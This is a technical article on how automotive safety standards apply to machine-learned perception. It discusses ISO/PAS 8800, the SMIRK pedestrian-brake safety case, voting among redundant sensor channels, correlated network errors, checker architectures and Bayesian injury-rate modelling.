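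Static analysis remains useful for the program that executes the network, where it can find ordinary malfunctions such as memory errors. But it does not show whether the weights lead to the right output. Some coding rules have no equivalent in a trained network. Salay and colleagues give the example of the rule against using one variable name for several things.

Code review is of little use for a trained network, because the network contains no formula that a reviewer can read and check. In the safety check, a reviewer can read the stopping-distance formula and notice that it omits the reaction time. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, regard this as a loss even where no specification exists, because everybody knows what pedestrians look like and a reviewer could spot bad logic in a pedestrian detector if the logic were readable.

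Several other methods still work. Engineers can test boundary values, such as a pedestrian exactly at the required detection distance, and experienced testers can use error guessing, which means trying inputs they expect to cause trouble. Neither method depends on how the component was built. Engineers can also inject faults by breaking links in the network or changing weights at random, then observe how the rest of the system responds. Redundancy is as useful for networks as for conventional software, although BMW could not lower the ASIL of its three channels under the standard's decomposition rule.

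### What counts as a pedestrian

Better tools could make some of these methods work for networks, but the lack of a specification is harder to fix. ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify completely what a component should do, refine the specification step by step and check each step against the one before. This lets them trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps prevent.

BMW's example requirement, to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with an error of at most 1 m, has precise numbers but doesn't define a pedestrian. A definition would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and exclude a shop-window dummy on the pavement. Salay and colleagues take up an argument by Spanfelner and others that a complete rule may be impossible to write. They cite psychological research suggesting that rules capture such human categories only in part, and that people also need examples. The difficulty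 of writing a rule is also why engineers train a network for the task instead of programming it.

The training examples cannot replace the specification, which covers every possible input. A training set is finite and may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the data are likely to contain few of them. The network may also learn details peculiar to the training set, and traffic may change after engineers collect the data. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the network to the same examples that would be used to check it.

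Engineers can still specify parts of the problem. They can define which data they need and check whether they have collected it. They can also write down properties that every correct answer must have. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet (2.7 m) tall, which a system could use to discard false detections. Such rules help less with missed pedestrians, because if the tracker reports no pedestrian, there is no height to check.

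### Early attempts to count what still applies

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of Part 6, 34 of them for single software units. They assumed that programmers would write the architecture in the usual way and use learning only inside the units. They sorted the unit-level techniques by whether they apply to learned components directly, after some adaptation, or not at all, and found that about 40% did not apply. Many of the highly recommended techniques applied directly, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

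Radlak and colleagues read the same analysis more favourably, concluding that developers can use or adapt 70% of the highly recommended unit-level techniques. They add that the analysis does not cover how well these techniques deal with the new kinds of failure. This omission matters more than the difference between the two percentages. A simple count gives a rule about variable names the same weight as a code review, and a technique may be applicable without finding anything, as with branch coverage.

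The 2018 report by Salay and Czarnecki is more informative because it separates the two obstacles. It covers 83 methods, apparently the earlier 75 plus eight coding guidelines. Salay and Czarnecki weighted each recommended method 1 and each highly recommended method 2. For each ASIL, they calculated the weighted share of methods that remain usable, then averaged the shares over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
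|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking a design or its code against the previous step, for example by review or analysis, while testing means running the software. A network that nobody can interpret is therefore still easy to test if a specification exists. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. Any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can be used on the detector.

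Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard treat functions differently depending on whether engineers can fully specify them. It could require conventional programming where a full specification is possible. For perception, it should accept learning but demand partial specifications, requirements on the training data and protection against errors, such as several recognisers with different models and training sets. They also wanted the tables to describe the purpose of a method. For example, the rule on variable names would become a general requirement to use accepted techniques for making an implementation clear. They wanted the definition of "hazard" to include harm without a malfunction, for instance when a driver trusts the automation too much and stops watching.

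Some of these ideas are now in other standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including foreseeable misuse by the driver, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers data and trained models. BMW also follows the advice on redundancy by using three trackers, each trained on its own data. Part 6 has changed less. Its 2018 edition still has tables for static code analysis and branch coverage, and Werling and colleagues apply them to the voter.

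### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

In 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain which parts of an AI system it covers and which remain under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 covers a trained model, including its weights. ISO 26262 covers conventional software that prepares the model's input, even if that software is part of the same AI system. In BMW's example, the trackers come under ISO/PAS 8800 and the voter comes under ISO 26262.

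*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm (2026), summarises ISO/PAS 8800. Under this specification, developers begin with safety requirements for the AI system, which they derive from the requirements on the vehicle function, desired properties such as robustness, a description of the possible inputs, and weaknesses found in analysis or on the road.

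The data set then gets its own development process, with requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Developers must link each safety requirement to the matching data requirements in both directions. If the system has to detect children at dusk, for example, they must be able to trace that requirement to one for images of children at dusk, and from there to the images. This restores some of the traceability that is lost without a specification.

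Developers verify the AI system by testing the model and its surrounding software in isolation, then validate it inside the larger system. After release, they must monitor it, respond to unacceptable risks and reapprove every modified version before it goes back into cars. Skoglund and colleagues note that if the AI system cannot meet its requirements, engineers may have to change the surrounding system, for instance by restricting the conditions in which it operates.

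An example from Abbaspour and colleagues also shows how little an assessor can learn from a QM rating. A level 2 system lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A learned component helps to determine whether the car is on one. If the component mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway itself, the system offers hands-off driving in the wrong place. They rate this S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. Under ISO 21448, however, they have to examine the remaining risk because the severity and controllability ratings are both above zero.

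They then derive requirements for the component. It must be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. Its accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 m, and may differ by no more than 2% between cities, suburbs and the countryside. It must calculate its confidence at least five times a second, and if that confidence drops below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

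Abbaspour and colleagues offer these figures only as a proof of concept, and they are not very consistent. Five results a second make 180,000 in ten hours. If each counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the other half of the requirement allows only one. The paper also mentions a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 km, so the target can be met only if no more than one error in a thousand causes an undesired event. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest measuring the resulting risk in tests and tightening the requirements until the risk is low enough.

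### BMW's two criticisms

Werling and colleagues developed their networks in line with ISO/PAS 8800 but consider it incomplete. They criticize it partly for not varying its methods by ASIL. The developers of a tracker get the same recommendations whether a failure would breach an ASIL A requirement or an ASIL D one. The level therefore determines how much work to do on conventional software but not on the networks, where most of the uncertainty lies.

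This omission is defensible because the marks in Part 6 reflect long experience with conventional software, and no comparable record shows which ways of collecting data or training a network make dangerous errors ten times rarer. A graded table would therefore suggest knowledge that nobody has. But developers still have to decide how much data and testing are enough, and the document contains no guidance on relating that decision to the hazard.

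Their other criticism is that ISO/PAS 8800 takes a component's permitted error rate as given, although the two older standards do not provide one for a level 3 system. An ASIL B rating does not specify how often a radar tracker may miss a stationary car. The acceptable rate depends on how often the car meets one, how fast it is going, and whether the camera and lidar tend to miss the same object. The Qualcomm example supports this criticism because it turns a general aim into precise requirements without explaining why 99% is the right accuracy rather than 99.99%.

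The October 2026 ballot for the next edition of ISO 26262 concerns Part 8, on supporting processes, so it does not decide whether the software tables in Part 6 will change.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

Carmakers rarely publish the full evidence for a learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published it for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake. They built SMIRK as open-source software for a driving simulator and warn that nobody should ever use it in a real car. With the software they published a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

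The operational design domain was kept as simple as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Sitting or lying pedestrians are out of scope.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it differs too much from them. A set of simple rules then checks whether the detection is physically plausible, for example whether the pedestrian is on the ground. The car brakes, always with full force, only if the detection passes these checks.

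The team's hazard analysis found two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, which may be fatal but is easy to control because the driver can brake. It could also brake for no reason, which the driver cannot counteract. The anomaly detector is there to prevent unnecessary braking.

Borg and colleagues built the safety case using AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. It has six stages, from defining the scope to testing the finished model in the system, and requires 34 documents and other items of evidence. As a counterpart to code review, experts from the participating organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification, which people can read, unlike the network's weights.

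The simulator offered eight human figures. The team had each of them walk or run through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. They also sent spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders across the road in 100 further scenarios to provoke false detections. They trained the detector on three of the figures, used two for their own tests and kept three for the final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The final verification gave these results, calculated from the published image counts:

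| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone made too many false detections, but the two networks combined met all three limits. Borg and colleagues conclude that they have sufficient evidence for using machine learning in SMIRK. The work is serious within its narrow domain, and its openness lets others check it. However, the numbers give several reasons for caution.

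The anomaly detector removed 307 false detections within 80 m, but it also rejected 2,762 correct ones, all of pedestrians within 50 m, where the car has the least room to stop. In the team's earlier tests with other figures, it had rejected only 21 correct detections. The number probably rose because some of the new figures looked too different from the three in the training data. A component meant to make the system safer may therefore make it ignore people who are dressed unusually. Checking the requirement does not reveal this problem, because 3.2% is still well below 7%.

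Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research, then checked in simulation that the accuracy threshold suited SMIRK. Nobody has derived the component's target from a tolerable number of injuries, which is the gap that BMW's engineers complain about.

Another requirement is that, in 99% of five-image sequences, the system does not miss a pedestrian more than once. The test report instead allows failures in 3% of sequences. The final failure rate was 2.3%, which is within the report's limit but above the 1% allowed by the original requirement.

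Even the first row of the table is hard to interpret. Its percentage is the number of correct detections divided by the number of all images, including almost 6,000 without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. Borg and colleagues list the evaluation of object detection as one of their main lessons. They call it non-intuitive and recommend that project teams train their members in it.

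The verification set also provides less evidence than its 208,884 images suggest. The simulator recorded ten images a second, so many show the same person a fraction of a step later. The pedestrian images come from 1,848 scenarios with three figures, only one of them a child. Some difficult cases are also rare. The earlier test set had only 778 images of partly hidden pedestrians, and the detector missed 22% of them.

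Borg and colleagues also point out that the simulator can produce many pedestrians but few realistic objects that could be mistaken for them. Cones and pyramids are a weak test for a system that would have to tell people from road signs, bushes and advertising posters. To extend the domain to night, rain or ordinary traffic, the team would need new data and tests, and the safety case is already large.

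### Networks that drive from end to end

SMIRK's detector has a narrow task, and engineers can compare its output with the pedestrian's true position. An end-to-end driving network turns raw sensor data directly into commands such as steering angles. Bojarski and others demonstrated this in 2016 with a network that learned to steer without separate software for detecting lanes or planning a path.

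In BMW's design, each tracker outputs a list of objects. Engineers can require the listed positions to be accurate to within 1 m and test this before connecting the tracker to the brakes. An end-to-end network has no such list. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) stresses that ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence for individual software components, including their safety requirements, verification and integration. A single network from camera to steering wheel is only one component, and its requirement is to drive safely.

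Salay and colleagues doubt that looking inside the trained network for a part that behaves like a lane detector would help much, because such a structure emerges during training and is unstable. Retraining the network on slightly different data may completely rearrange the structure, and the old evidence would then no longer apply. They also cite work showing that end-to-end training can sometimes need exponentially more data than training a system with separate parts. They therefore advise against encouraging end-to-end networks in ISO 26262, and Radlak and colleagues left such networks out of their proposal.

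Without internal requirements, engineers have to test the behaviour of the whole car. For the blocked lane, Werling and colleagues estimate that directly demonstrating the permitted failure probability would require about two million successful encounters. At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 100 million hours of driving.

Another option is to put a simple monitor around the network. Skoglund and colleagues do this for a learned component that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. A conventional monitor measures voltage and temperature and can block the estimate before the battery overheats. The strict safety requirements then apply to the monitor, which engineers can develop with established methods. But Skoglund and colleagues stress that the monitor must be able to intervene in every type of failure, or the learned component retains some of the safety requirements.

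That condition is much harder to meet for driving. A thermometer can monitor a battery without modelling how the battery works, but a monitor that is supposed to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian must detect the pedestrian. It therefore needs its own perception, which will probably also be learned. A steering limiter avoids this problem, but it prevents only violent movements and would not stop the car from steering gently into an obstacle.

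*UniSTPA* (2025) proposes a safety analysis framework for end-to-end driving. Its name refers to system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that analysts using STPA model the system as a set of controllers, sensors, actuators and people, and look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given situation. They then derive constraints and work out how the system could violate them. STPA suits an end-to-end network better than a table of coding methods does, because braking too late is unsafe regardless of what is inside the network. STPA can give engineers a better list of what to prevent, but they still need evidence that the network prevents it often enough.

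Large language models in cars raise a similar problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines them against the existing standards, concentrating on response time and value alignment, which is whether a model behaves in line with human values and intentions. The paper finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, and that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for language models. It also notes that a company using such a model may have no access to its internal characteristics. Such a carmaker can test the model's answers and restrict what it may control, but may be unable to trace a safety requirement to the training data, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls for.

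## Sharing a safety requirement among redundant channels

When engineers cannot make a single component reliable enough, they can have several components do the same job. Under an ISO 26262 rule called decomposition, these redundant elements share a safety requirement, and engineers may develop each element at a lower ASIL than that of the requirement. For example, two ASIL B elements may together meet an ASIL D requirement. If QM counts as 0 and ASIL A to D count as 1 to 4, the numbers of the two elements must add up to that of the original requirement. An ASIL D requirement can therefore also be split into C and A, or D and QM.

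Adding levels is a crude way to multiply probabilities, as in the rating table. If two elements each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands.

Decomposition requires that the elements be sufficiently independent and that each meet the original requirement by itself. For example, a parking brake must not engage at motorway speed. One processor runs the brake motor and ignores the driver's switch at that speed. A second processor cuts the motor's power at that speed, so the brake engages only if both processors fail.

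The two processors would no longer be independent if they read the same speed sensor and that sensor reported a standstill. Shared hardware can also make redundant functions dependent, as Kölbl and Leue (2018) describe in *Automated Functional Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*. In their model, a processor that loses power stops every software function running on it, while one with a flipped bit may keep running but pass errors to its functions. Two redundant functions on one processor give little protection against either fault. Kölbl and Leue expect automated cars to run many functions on a few processors, partly to save money, so engineers have to check which functions share a processor.

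### Two votes out of three

BMW's example design for the partially blocked lane requires two of the three channels to agree, so an error in only one channel cannot make the car miss an obstacle or brake needlessly.

To estimate how often the channels fail, the engineers re-enact the scenario 1,000 times on a test track, with conditions drawn at random from a model of fleet data. In the example, the camera, lidar and radar channels miss the stopped car zero, one and two times, the same record as in the pedestrian example. The rule of adding one miss and two trials comes from a Bayesian estimate. Before the test, Werling and colleagues treat every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The results then shift the weight towards the values that explain them best. The outcome is a beta distribution, and its average is

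(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

This is one half before the first trial and moves towards the observed proportion as trials accumulate. The three channels again get 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same car is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Each of the three products includes the case in which all channels miss, so the last term removes the double counting. The products add up to 11/1002², and the last term is negligible, so p is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or 11 in a million. Dividing misses by trials would have given 2 in a million, which is too optimistic by a factor of more than five.

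The same three probabilities show what the voting rule contributes:

| Requests needed for braking | Probability of missing the car | Can one false detection trigger braking? |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 6 in a billion | Yes |
| Two of three | 11 in a million | No |
| Three of three | 6 in 1,000 | No |

If the car brakes whenever one channel requests it, misses are extremely rare, but the car also brakes for every phantom object that any sensor reports. Requiring requests from all three channels makes the system worse at detecting obstacles than any of its sensors.

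Engineers could also ignore the design and test the system as a black box. By the same formula, they would need about 90,000 encounters without a failure to reach an estimate of 11 in a million. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000 and conclude that knowing the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

The estimate of 11 failures in a million encounters is still 22 times too high for the blocked lane, where the system may fail in at most 5 out of 10 million. The formula would give the permitted value if all three channels got through about 2,450 encounters without a miss. A black-box test would take two million encounters, so the reduction in testing is even larger for this target, but it depends entirely on the assumption that the channels fail independently.

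### When the channels miss the same car

Suppose all three channels miss the same car once in 10,000 encounters for a shared reason. These shared misses add 100 failures per million encounters to the 11 from independent misses, so the voter fails about ten times as often as calculated. Better sensors will not help unless they remove the shared reason. The test is also unlikely to reveal the problem, because its 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of including no such case.

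Reliability engineers call a failure that affects several components at once a common-cause failure. One way to account for such failures is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all components. For a sensor that misses 2 cars in 1,000, a share of 5% produces one joint miss in 10,000 cars. Werling and colleagues mention such models but point out that the share is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

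Their example of a common cause is a stationary object, which radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing from the background. Suppose that each sensor misses 1 in 100 stationary objects and no moving ones, and that one object in ten is stationary. Both sensors then miss 1 in 10,000 stationary objects, or 1 in 100,000 of all objects. This is ten times the rate obtained by multiplying the sensors' overall miss rates, which are 1 in 1,000 each and give 1 in a million.

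BMW's engineers avoid this mistake by estimating each sensor's performance separately for each hazard scenario. The car in the blocked lane is always stationary, so the test results already include that difficulty. If they find another common cause, such as a certain type of vehicle, they can split the data again. This works only for causes they have thought of, and every split leaves less data for each case.

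Rain shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to coincide with long braking distances. BMW's example system must not activate in rain, which avoids much of this risk, though a road can stay wet after the rain stops.

The channels also share some information, including the lane estimate. If that estimate wrongly places the stopped car in the next lane, the radar may detect the car perfectly and still not request braking. Werling and colleagues leave such errors out of their example on the grounds that lane estimation is itself redundant.

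Other causes can be inside the sensors. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They warn that redundancy may not be enough when all three types of sensor degrade together. Their toolkit has 94 routines for adding faults, at four levels of severity, to recorded sensor data. Engineers can use it to test how a voter performs with several degraded sensors, but they need other data to learn how often this happens on the road.

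### How often networks make the same mistakes

BMW trains its three trackers on separate data sets and checks the shared training tools for errors. Whether this makes the trackers independent is an empirical question. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) studied it on small academic tasks in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*

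They measured the correlation ρ between the errors of two networks, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If each network fails with a small probability p, both fail together with a probability of about

ρp + p²

Even a small correlation between failures can account for most of the probability that both networks fail together. If each network fails with probability p = 0.002, two independent networks fail together 4 times in a million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to 24 in a million. The correlation has to be about as small as p before the pair performs nearly as well as two independent networks.

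The measured correlations were far higher. Pairs of networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71 when recognising handwritten letters and about 0.74 when classifying small photographs. Training them on separate images reduced these correlations to 0.58 and about 0.65. Giving the two networks different structures or different starting weights made little difference. BMW's choice of separate training data was therefore the most effective of the precautions tested, but most of the correlation remained.

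In the experiment that most resembles a car with several sensors, five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle. The average correlation was about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues tried to reduce it further by penalising the networks during training for making the same mistakes. The strongest penalty reduced it to 0.15, but three of the five networks then recognised no more than a quarter of the digits.

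If two of BMW's channels, each missing 2 cars in 1,000, had a correlation of 0.25, they would miss the same car about 5 times in 10,000, around 45 times the failure probability calculated for the whole voter. The figure is not an estimate for BMW's car, because the networks in the experiments were simple and often wrong, and two views of a digit have more in common than a photograph and a radar echo. Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not directly apply to cameras, lidars and radars. But the experiments show that engineers cannot generally assume networks fail independently just because they were trained separately.

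Engineers could try to show that the correlation between their own sensors is low enough, but this would take about as many trials as a black-box test. For a pair of sensors, the correlation must be no larger than about the square root of the failure probability permitted for the whole system. The uncertainty of a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so the number of trials must be roughly one divided by the permitted failure probability. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues considered, demonstrating better-than-human safety directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Using two independent systems would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise the number to about 37 billion.

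The case for independence therefore has to rest largely on engineering knowledge, for example that darkness affects a camera but not a radar. This is reasonable evidence against the causes that engineers know about, but weaker evidence against unknown ones, which would have to be very rare to meet a failure probability of 5 in 10 million.

### Why BMW's channels kept their level

Redundancy also protects against software faults. If a programming error crashes the radar channel, the camera and lidar can still trigger the brakes. Werling and colleagues argue that engineers could therefore develop the channels to a lower ASIL. Decomposition would allow them to divide the requirement to avoid the partially blocking vehicle, which is rated ASIL B, between two ASIL A elements.

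The second condition prevents this because each channel would have to meet the original requirement alone, and a channel that misses one stopped car in 1,000 does not. Every channel therefore stays at ASIL B, however many others there are. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard, which assumes that an element without faults does what its specification requires. That assumption holds for the parking-brake processors but not for any sensor channel with a learned tracker.

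The condition makes sense because the same redundancy has to cover both software faults and missed objects. If a fault silently disables the best of the three channels, the car brakes only when both of the others detect the obstacle. At least one of them misses it in about 5 out of 1,000 encounters, which makes the system roughly 450 times less reliable than calculated for three working channels.

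Whether this is acceptable depends on how often such a fault is present. If it disabled the channel in one encounter out of 10,000, it would add 5 failures in 10 million encounters, which is the maximum allowed for the blocked lane. A limit well below one in 10,000 is still much easier to meet than the limit of 5 in 10 million for a single channel working alone. These numbers support BMW's argument that a channel in a redundant system needs less protection from software faults, provided that the channels are independent.

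Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could allow calculating how software faults and performance insufficiencies combine. They concede that the industry would first have to agree on the assumptions, including the rate of undetected software faults.

### A simple checker for a learned driver

Another option is to give the components different jobs. In an architecture called Doer/Checker/Fallback, the doer plans how the car should drive, and the checker tests whether the plan is safe. If it is not, the fallback takes over and, for instance, stops the car. The doer can be a large learned system, while the checker can be much simpler because it only has to reject dangerous plans, not find good ones.

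An architecture with a doer, a checker and a fallback suits decomposition well. Engineers can divide an ASIL D requirement by assigning QM to the doer and ASIL D to the checker and fallback together. The checker and fallback must then prevent the hazard whatever the doer does. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024*, a working group of The Autonomous, an initiative with members from industry and academia, favours this architecture because it makes decomposition easier. The group names sufficient independence as a key challenge.

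Mobileye, which develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, has a similar design called Primary/Guardian/Fallback, motivated by the fact that voting does not work for every decision. Three channels can vote on whether to brake, but if one proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight on, there is no majority. The primary system instead makes a proposal, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks whether it is valid. If it is not, the car uses the fallback's proposal.

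Mobileye states that if each part fails with a probability of at most ε, independently of the others, the error of the whole is of the order of ε². This is because the design, like BMW's voter, fails exactly when at least two of its three parts fail. If the primary's proposal is wrong, the car fails if the guardian accepts it, or if the guardian rejects it and the fallback is also wrong. If the proposal is correct, the car fails only if the guardian rejects it and the fallback is wrong. With ε at one in 1,000, this gives about 3 failures in a million. A common cause affects the result just as strongly here. For example, if fog hides an obstacle from both the primary and the guardian, the guardian will approve a plan to drive into it.

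A checker that rejects too many good plans keeps forcing the car to fall back to a safe stop. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023) propose an architecture with several channels in *The Safety Shell*, and find that existing safeguards of this kind improve safety but seriously reduce availability. Frequent stops on a motorway are also hazardous.

*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke et al., 2026) proposes building the redundancy into a single neural network. Each sensor has its own encoder, a part of the network that converts the sensor's data into a common numerical form. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, combines the results, and further parts of the network derive objects or driving commands from them. If one sensor fails, the others should still provide enough information. The paper compares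 the separate encoders to the independent elements of a decomposition.

The comparison is not convincing so far. No encoder determines on its own whether the car brakes, so none can meet the safety requirement alone. Everything after the encoders is also common to all sensors. The implementation Kirchner and colleagues describe even projects the lidar points onto the camera image before a single encoder processes both, so a calibration error would affect the combined data. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the general objection that sensors whose data the car merges in one channel may be redundant but are not independent. Mud on the camera lens can spoil the result even if the radar and lidar would have been sufficient without the camera. Kirchner and colleagues present only a concept and leave the verification of independence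 to future work.

### What the checker has to perceive

A checker can carry the safety requirement only if it has reliable information about the road. Even a simple rule, such as comparing the distance to an obstacle with the stopping distance, requires a measurement of the obstacle's distance. In BMW's production system, which Werling and colleagues compare to both checker architectures, this measurement comes from the individual sensor channels. The safety limits that trigger the fallback path are conventional calculations, but they use the output of learned trackers. The checker therefore has the same performance insufficiencies as the voter.

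The least demanding solution is to check the learned component's output for signs of failure. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes such a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor's only rule was that the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90% of the images while an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 m in front of the car. In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor flagged 29 of these failures.

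In one case, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 images in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had been there a moment earlier and had not left the area. The monitor needed less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time. However, Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so a high success rate was to be expected.

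In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor did not flag the error. Yang and Wang suggest adding a rule that the detector must not classify a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check this because it has a record of what each object really is, but a car on the road has no such record, so its monitor would need a second way to recognise the pedestrian. It would also need one for a pedestrian whom the detector never detected, since someone who was never in the detector's output cannot disappear from it.

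A checker with its own sensor can avoid some of this difficulty by not classifying objects. To stop for the car in the blocked lane, it only needs to detect that something solid is in the way. A lidar measures the positions of surfaces directly, and conventional software can test whether any surface stands above the road within the stopping distance. Engineers could specify such software fully and develop it to a high ASIL. It would react the same way to a statue and a pedestrian, so confusing the two would not matter.

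The lidar could still miss dark surfaces that reflect little light, or register spray as an obstacle. The checker would also need to determine where the car is about to drive, which is simple for a straight path and harder where lanes merge. It also could not anticipate what people will do. A pedestrian at the kerb is outside the car's path until they step into the road, and by then the car may be too close to stop. To slow the car in time, the checker would have to recognise the pedestrian and predict their next step, which is the task engineers gave to the learned component. A simple checker is therefore much more plausible for stationary obstacles on a motorway than for pedestrians in a city.

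## From sensor errors to an injury rate

The voting calculation shows how often BMW's three channels miss a stopped car. A manufacturer who promises fewer injuries than human drivers cause must also know how fast the automated car then hits it, and how badly people get hurt. The formula from the hazard analysis gives a first answer:

injury rate = scenario rate × probability of wrong behaviour × probability of collision × probability of injury

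For a dangerous scenario such as the partially blocked lane, BMW's engineers later replace this formula with a statistical model of every step from sensor error to injury.

### Where the simple formula fails

Multiplying averages can give the wrong answer when one condition affects several of them. Suppose that half of all encounters happen at low speed and half at high speed. At low speed the car behaves wrongly once in 1,000 encounters, and 1% of the resulting collisions cause a severe injury. At high speed the figures are 9 in 1,000 and 19%. The averages are 5 in 1,000 and 10%, which multiply to 5 severe injuries in 10,000 encounters. Calculating the injury rate at each speed and then averaging gives 8.6 in 10,000, because the car fails more often at high speed, where collisions are also more likely to cause severe injury.

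The formula would still be exact if the injury probability came from the collisions that this system causes. Engineers have no such collisions to study, so they take the figure from general accident statistics, where slow and fast crashes occur in different proportions. Lorries are another example given by Werling and colleagues. Their length can make them hard to track, and a car's crash protection may work differently against a lorry than against another car.

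The formula also classifies behaviour only as right or wrong, but a car that brakes slightly late may still stop in time, or it may hit the obstacle at walking pace.

Engineers can compensate by choosing pessimistic values or by splitting the scenario into narrower ones. A detailed model is more accurate, but it no longer has separate factors that engineers can sort into classes of severity, exposure and controllability. They therefore still need the rough estimates to determine the ASIL, even when they have better estimates of the risk.

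### How late each channel detects the car

The model starts with the performance variables, which are random variables that describe how far a component departs from its requirement. For the blocked lane, BMW's experts reviewed the design and decided that the main uncertainties were in the three trackers. A tracker may report the stopped car too late or not at all, or get the car's position or speed wrong.

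The engineers combine all these errors in one variable per channel, the detection distance. This is the distance at which the channel first reports the position and speed of the stopped car's critical corner within set tolerances. The engineers always assume the worst error the tolerances allow. Another variable describes how much farther the braking car travels than it should.

They avoid a pass mark such as "detected at 28 m or more", because a detection at 27 m would then count as a total failure of the channel, even though it might lead only to a light bump.

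### A network of causes

The detection distance varies between encounters, partly because of influence factors that engineers identify beforehand through experiments on a test track. In the example, these factors are the automated car's speed and the stopped car's sideways offset and angle. Speed matters because the software waits for several consistent readings before it reports an object, and a faster car travels farther in that time.

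The engineers connect these quantities in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects, together with a probability distribution for every node given the nodes that point to it. The probability of any complete combination of values is then the product of these smaller distributions:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f(x₁ | its causes) × … × f(xₙ | its causes)

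In the blocked-lane network, each of the three detection distances depends on speed, offset and angle. The collision speed depends on these distances, the car's speed, the braking error and how far the stopped car intrudes into the lane. The probability of injury depends on the collision speed, the intrusion depth and the stopped car's mass.

The product form has a practical advantage, because nobody has a data set that covers everything from radar echoes to broken bones. The engineers can estimate each node from whatever source suits it:

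| Part of the model | Source in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed, offset, angle and intrusion depth | Customer fleet |
| Type of stopped vehicle (72% cars, 28% lorries) | Customer fleet |
| Mass of a vehicle of that type | German in-depth accident study |
| Detection distances | 1,000 test-track runs |
| Injury probability for a given impact | Published curves based on accident data |

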